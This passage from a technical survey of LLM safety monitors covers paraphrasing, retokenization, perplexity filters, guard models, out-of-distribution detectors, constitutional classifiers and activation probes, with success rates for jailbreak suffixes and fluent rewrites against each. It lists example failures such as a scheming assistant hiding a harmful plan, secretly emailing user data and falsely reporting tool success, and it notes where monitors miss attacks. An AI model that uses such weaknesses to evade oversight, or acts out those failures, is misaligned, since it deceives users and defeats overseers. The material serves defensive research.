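In the tests on Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing cut the success rate of unreadable strings from 84–99% to below 1%. It worked just as well against one kind of readable instruction, but TAP's instructions still succeeded 36–40% of the time. Gemini 2.0 was more vulnerable. TAP's best instruction succeeded in 77% of cases despite paraphrasing, and in 95% when the search took paraphrasing into account. The best unreadable string succeeded in 18% and 5% of cases, respectively. Paraphrasing didn't reduce the quality of email summaries, though Shi and colleagues expect it to lose details from complicated prompts. It also adds a delay, because the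 main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

In a test by Kim and colleagues, paraphrasing was similarly weak against informed attackers. It stopped nearly all ordinary suffixes but only 10–38% of attacks designed with paraphrasing in mind.

A milder defence changes how the tokenizer splits the text, but not the text itself. Jain and colleagues randomly skipped 40% of the merges that byte-pair encoding normally makes. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 79% to 52% for Vicuna and from 95% to 52% for Guanaco, but did not fall for Falcon. Prompts took up more tokens, and answers to ordinary instructions were somewhat worse.

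The new splits also seemed to weaken some models' refusals. Without a suffix, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 6% of requests with normal tokens and 11% with the unusual splits. Guanaco's rate rose from 31% to 33%, while Falcon's fell from 78% to 73%. These changes are small and inconsistent, but Vicuna's fits Geh and colleagues' finding that deliberately chosen splits can get harmful requests past safety training. Jain and colleagues suggest training models to refuse harmful requests with unusual splits, which would make this defence safer to use.

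### What a flag can establish

A flag means that the scoring model assigned some text a low probability. The text could be an adversarial suffix, but it could also be a tracking number or a question in a language the model predicts poorly. Sending flagged prompts to a guard model is therefore better than refusing them automatically.

A prompt that passes the filter can still be harmful, because a harmful request in plain English is ordinary text. In the 2023 tests, Jain and colleagues set their thresholds so that every harmful request without a suffix would pass.

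The filter also can't check vectors that someone supplies directly, such as soft prompts or the vectors from an altered image, because such vectors have no perplexity. Converting them to their nearest tokens would not solve the problem, since those tokens can form ordinary text, as they did for Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts.

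## Safety classifiers and detectors of unfamiliar input

A guard model is a separate model, usually a language model, that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. It can recognise a harmful request in plain English, which a perplexity filter cannot, but it often misses kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how far an input lies from that data. It catches some failures that a guard model misses, but also flags unusual conversations that are harmless. Other monitors read the monitored model's answers or internal activations.

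### How a guard model learns

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model that Meta built by training Llama 2 7B further on labelled conversations. Specialists labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs as safe or unsafe and noted the kind of harm, such as violence or criminal planning. The team used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

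The guard model reads a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the conversation. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories involved. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, so a provider can choose how high it must be to trigger a block.

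In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the guard to apply whatever list it reads, so a company with different rules can change the list without retraining the guard.

### Why a guard may share the model's blind spots

A guard model and the model it monitors usually learn from similar text, so an input that misleads one may also mislead the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Neither study tested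 safety verdicts.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared three versions of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim but wording that ranged from indirect to blunt. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The next table shows how many requests each of four guards flagged when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

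| Guard | All blunt requests | All indirect requests | Indirect, model refused | Indirect, model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

All four guards did worse on the requests the model answered, where a guard matters most. The gap was large for Llama Guard 3 and small for gpt-oss-safeguard.

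Guards seem to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. Karne took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunter and indirect requests, then added that difference to its activations for indirect requests that the model had answered. This raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A difference computed from harmless requests alone had nearly the same effect. Training Qwen3Guard on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests at least partly fixed this weakness, raising its recall (the share of bad cases it catches) on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

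These requests were all readable. There is less evidence on nonsense strings, but a small test of a classifier called *Reflex-Guard* (2026) suggests the opposite. At its default threshold, it flagged all 60 harmful prompts with nonsense suffixes and none of 60 readable prompts that restructured the request. A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain English, so a guard can still read it. A suffix also optimised against the guard might evade it more often.

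### Testing guards on failures they have never seen

Published scores can overstate how well a guard handles new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard 8B scored 91.0% on prompts from public tests and 33.8% on new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped only 6.5 points between the two sets. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether the prompts a released guard fails on were in its training data.

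Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe for training guards, and 533,620 general examples of following instructions. It leaves out seven kinds of failure and uses them only for testing:

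- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example by encoding it.
- **False reports about tools:** the assistant announces that it has created a playlist, although the tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use:** a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
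- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan, which its friendly answer conceals.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant praises the user lavishly instead of giving an honest answer.
- **Controlling behaviour:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions.

The first four involve unusual prompts, and the other three pair familiar prompts with unusual answers. Apart from some encoded jailbreaks, MOOD's inputs are readable, so its results apply to nonsense strings only by analogy.

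A language model checked the guards' training data for the held-out failures. It flagged under 3% of conversations for six of the failures and 7.8% for controlling behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the checker's mistakes. Any real matches may help explain why the guard did best on controlling behaviour.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold t so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations:

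P( score(x) > t ) = 0.01 for familiar safe conversations x

Recall is then the share of failures that score above t.

### Mahalanobis distance and the combined score

The guard estimates whether a conversation is harmful. Feng and colleagues added detectors that estimate whether it is unfamiliar. One computes the conversation's perplexity with a model trained on safe conversations. The other uses the guard's own activations at the last token. From the safe training conversations, it learns the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

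distance(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, a and b. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

distance² = (a + b)² / 3.6 + (a − b)² / 0.4

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both about 2.1 from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.6 and 4.7. Although neither 1.5 nor −1.5 is unusual on its own, the second point is much more unusual than the first because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions.

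The researchers then added the two kinds of score:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The weight λ was necessary because Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100, while guard scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and did not tune it on the held-out failures. As an example with invented numbers, if λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6, a conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 scores −3 + 0.1 × 60 = 3 and passes. With the same guard score and a distance of 95, it scores 6.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard classifies it as safe.

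### What the detectors caught

These are the recall figures for guards based on Gemma 2 9B, with 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe cases | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
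| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these averages include the familiar cases. On the seven unfamiliar failures, average recall is 31.3% for the guard alone and 39.2% with both detectors, so the detectors help by about the same amount but from a lower starting point.

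Combining five guards did not help, because guards trained on the same data gave highly correlated scores. The combination averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard.

All the methods nearly failed on tool use and insecure code. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations were labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned that tool calls are harmless. Perplexity helps little because it is averaged over the whole conversation, and a false claim about an error takes up only a few tokens.

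The researchers suggest that the Mahalanobis detector helps most with failures whose activations lie furthest from the familiar ones. But they measured improvement relative to the guard's original recall, which exaggerates gains when that recall is very low. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 guard, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

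They also argue that adding detectors can help more than making the guard 20 times larger. A Qwen guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion version alone. But the 2-billion version of Gemma 2 with both detectors averaged only 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27-billion version alone. The detectors also helped less under a stricter limit on false alarms. When only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations could be flagged, adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both raised the 9-billion guard's average by at most 2.3 points.

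### Does more varied training data help?

Commercial guards are trained on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's guards, which might make them better at recognising new ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the seven held-out failures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each.

An improvement could arise only because two failures are similar, as the two tool failures are. The researchers therefore also trained guards with one extra failure each and counted a case as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. If variety itself matters, the guard trained on all six failures should do better than the six separate guards combined.

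| Test set | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard trained on six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

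Variety clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference or seemed to hurt elsewhere. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone. That is reasonable, but the comparison probably understates the benefit, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%, which gives them an advantage over a single guard.

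The single guards trained on six failures averaged 51.8% across the seven tests, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors added. Some of that gain comes from similarities between the failures, but a developer who can collect more kinds of failure should evidently do so before adding detectors.

### False alarms on harmless Swahili

To measure how often monitors flag conversations that are safe but unfamiliar, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. A service that used the Mahalanobis monitor would be almost useless to Swahili speakers.

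Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "familiar" cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. A developer who notices such mistakes can therefore reduce them with only a few examples. But 7.6% is still far above the 1% for familiar conversations, and other languages or specialised subjects might need the same correction. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether the corrected detector, or the guard alone, would catch harm in Swahili.

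### Reading the answer as well as the request

A nonsense suffix or an altered vector can be unreadable but still produce an answer in ordinary language, which a safety classifier can check without interpreting the input. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, reading only the answers, blocked 52–56% of them for each of three suffix styles.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained, one for a model's inputs and one for its outputs. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each kind, varied these through translation, rewording and known types of attack, and trained the classifiers on the results. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates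 whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer midway.

About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype safety classifier, with rewards of up to $15,000. Their goal was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the cost of running it.

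On a sample of prompts from the human testers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Most of this reduction came from the input classifier, but Sharma and colleagues list optimised suffixes among the attacks that the output classifier helps to stop.

An answer can also look harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the request. To reduce computation, a smaller classifier screens all traffic first. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations.

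| System | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The table counts an attack as a serious flaw if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably, and chance could explain the difference between the first and last rows. The savings are much clearer, as the final version costs less than a twenty-eighth as much as the first. None of these figures guarantees safety. With considerable effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the reward programme found attacks that worked across the questions on the two-stage version without the probe.

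### Reading internal activations

A probe is cheap because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. In their final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier and the system combines the two scores:

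final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On past attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a text classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Karne got a less encouraging result with two probes and a third method that reads activations. They caught only 21–24% of the indirect requests that Gemma 4 answered, compared with 66–71% of those it refused. With false alarms held at 1%, flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it was never better than using the best monitor alone. Karne's results may differ from Anthropic's because Karne's monitors read only requests, while Anthropic's also read answers. Karne also found that the model's internal signal of harm was weaker for the requests it answered, so a probe that relies on that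 signal detects them less well.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The table shows how many attacks were missed by their chosen probe and by Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text-based guard.

| Kind of attack | Missed by probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
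| Known attack techniques, including added suffixes | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Fluent rewrites by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The first row is closest to this report's nonsense strings, but it mixes suffixes with other techniques. Like perplexity filters, the probe performed worst on fluent text.

A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose instead averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting a high score, as a windowed perplexity filter does. They trained it only on shorter prompts, yet it worked on prompts of up to about a million tokens. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the estimated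 error was lower than with either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

In principle, activations can also reveal the effects of soft prompts and altered images, which a guard that reads only the input text cannot detect. The experiments at Anthropic and Google did not test such inputs. The probes that recognise evil twins detect strangeness rather than harm, so they might complement these monitors. But an attacker who can optimise an input against the model may also be able to optimise it against a probe, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attacks that adapt to the monitor.
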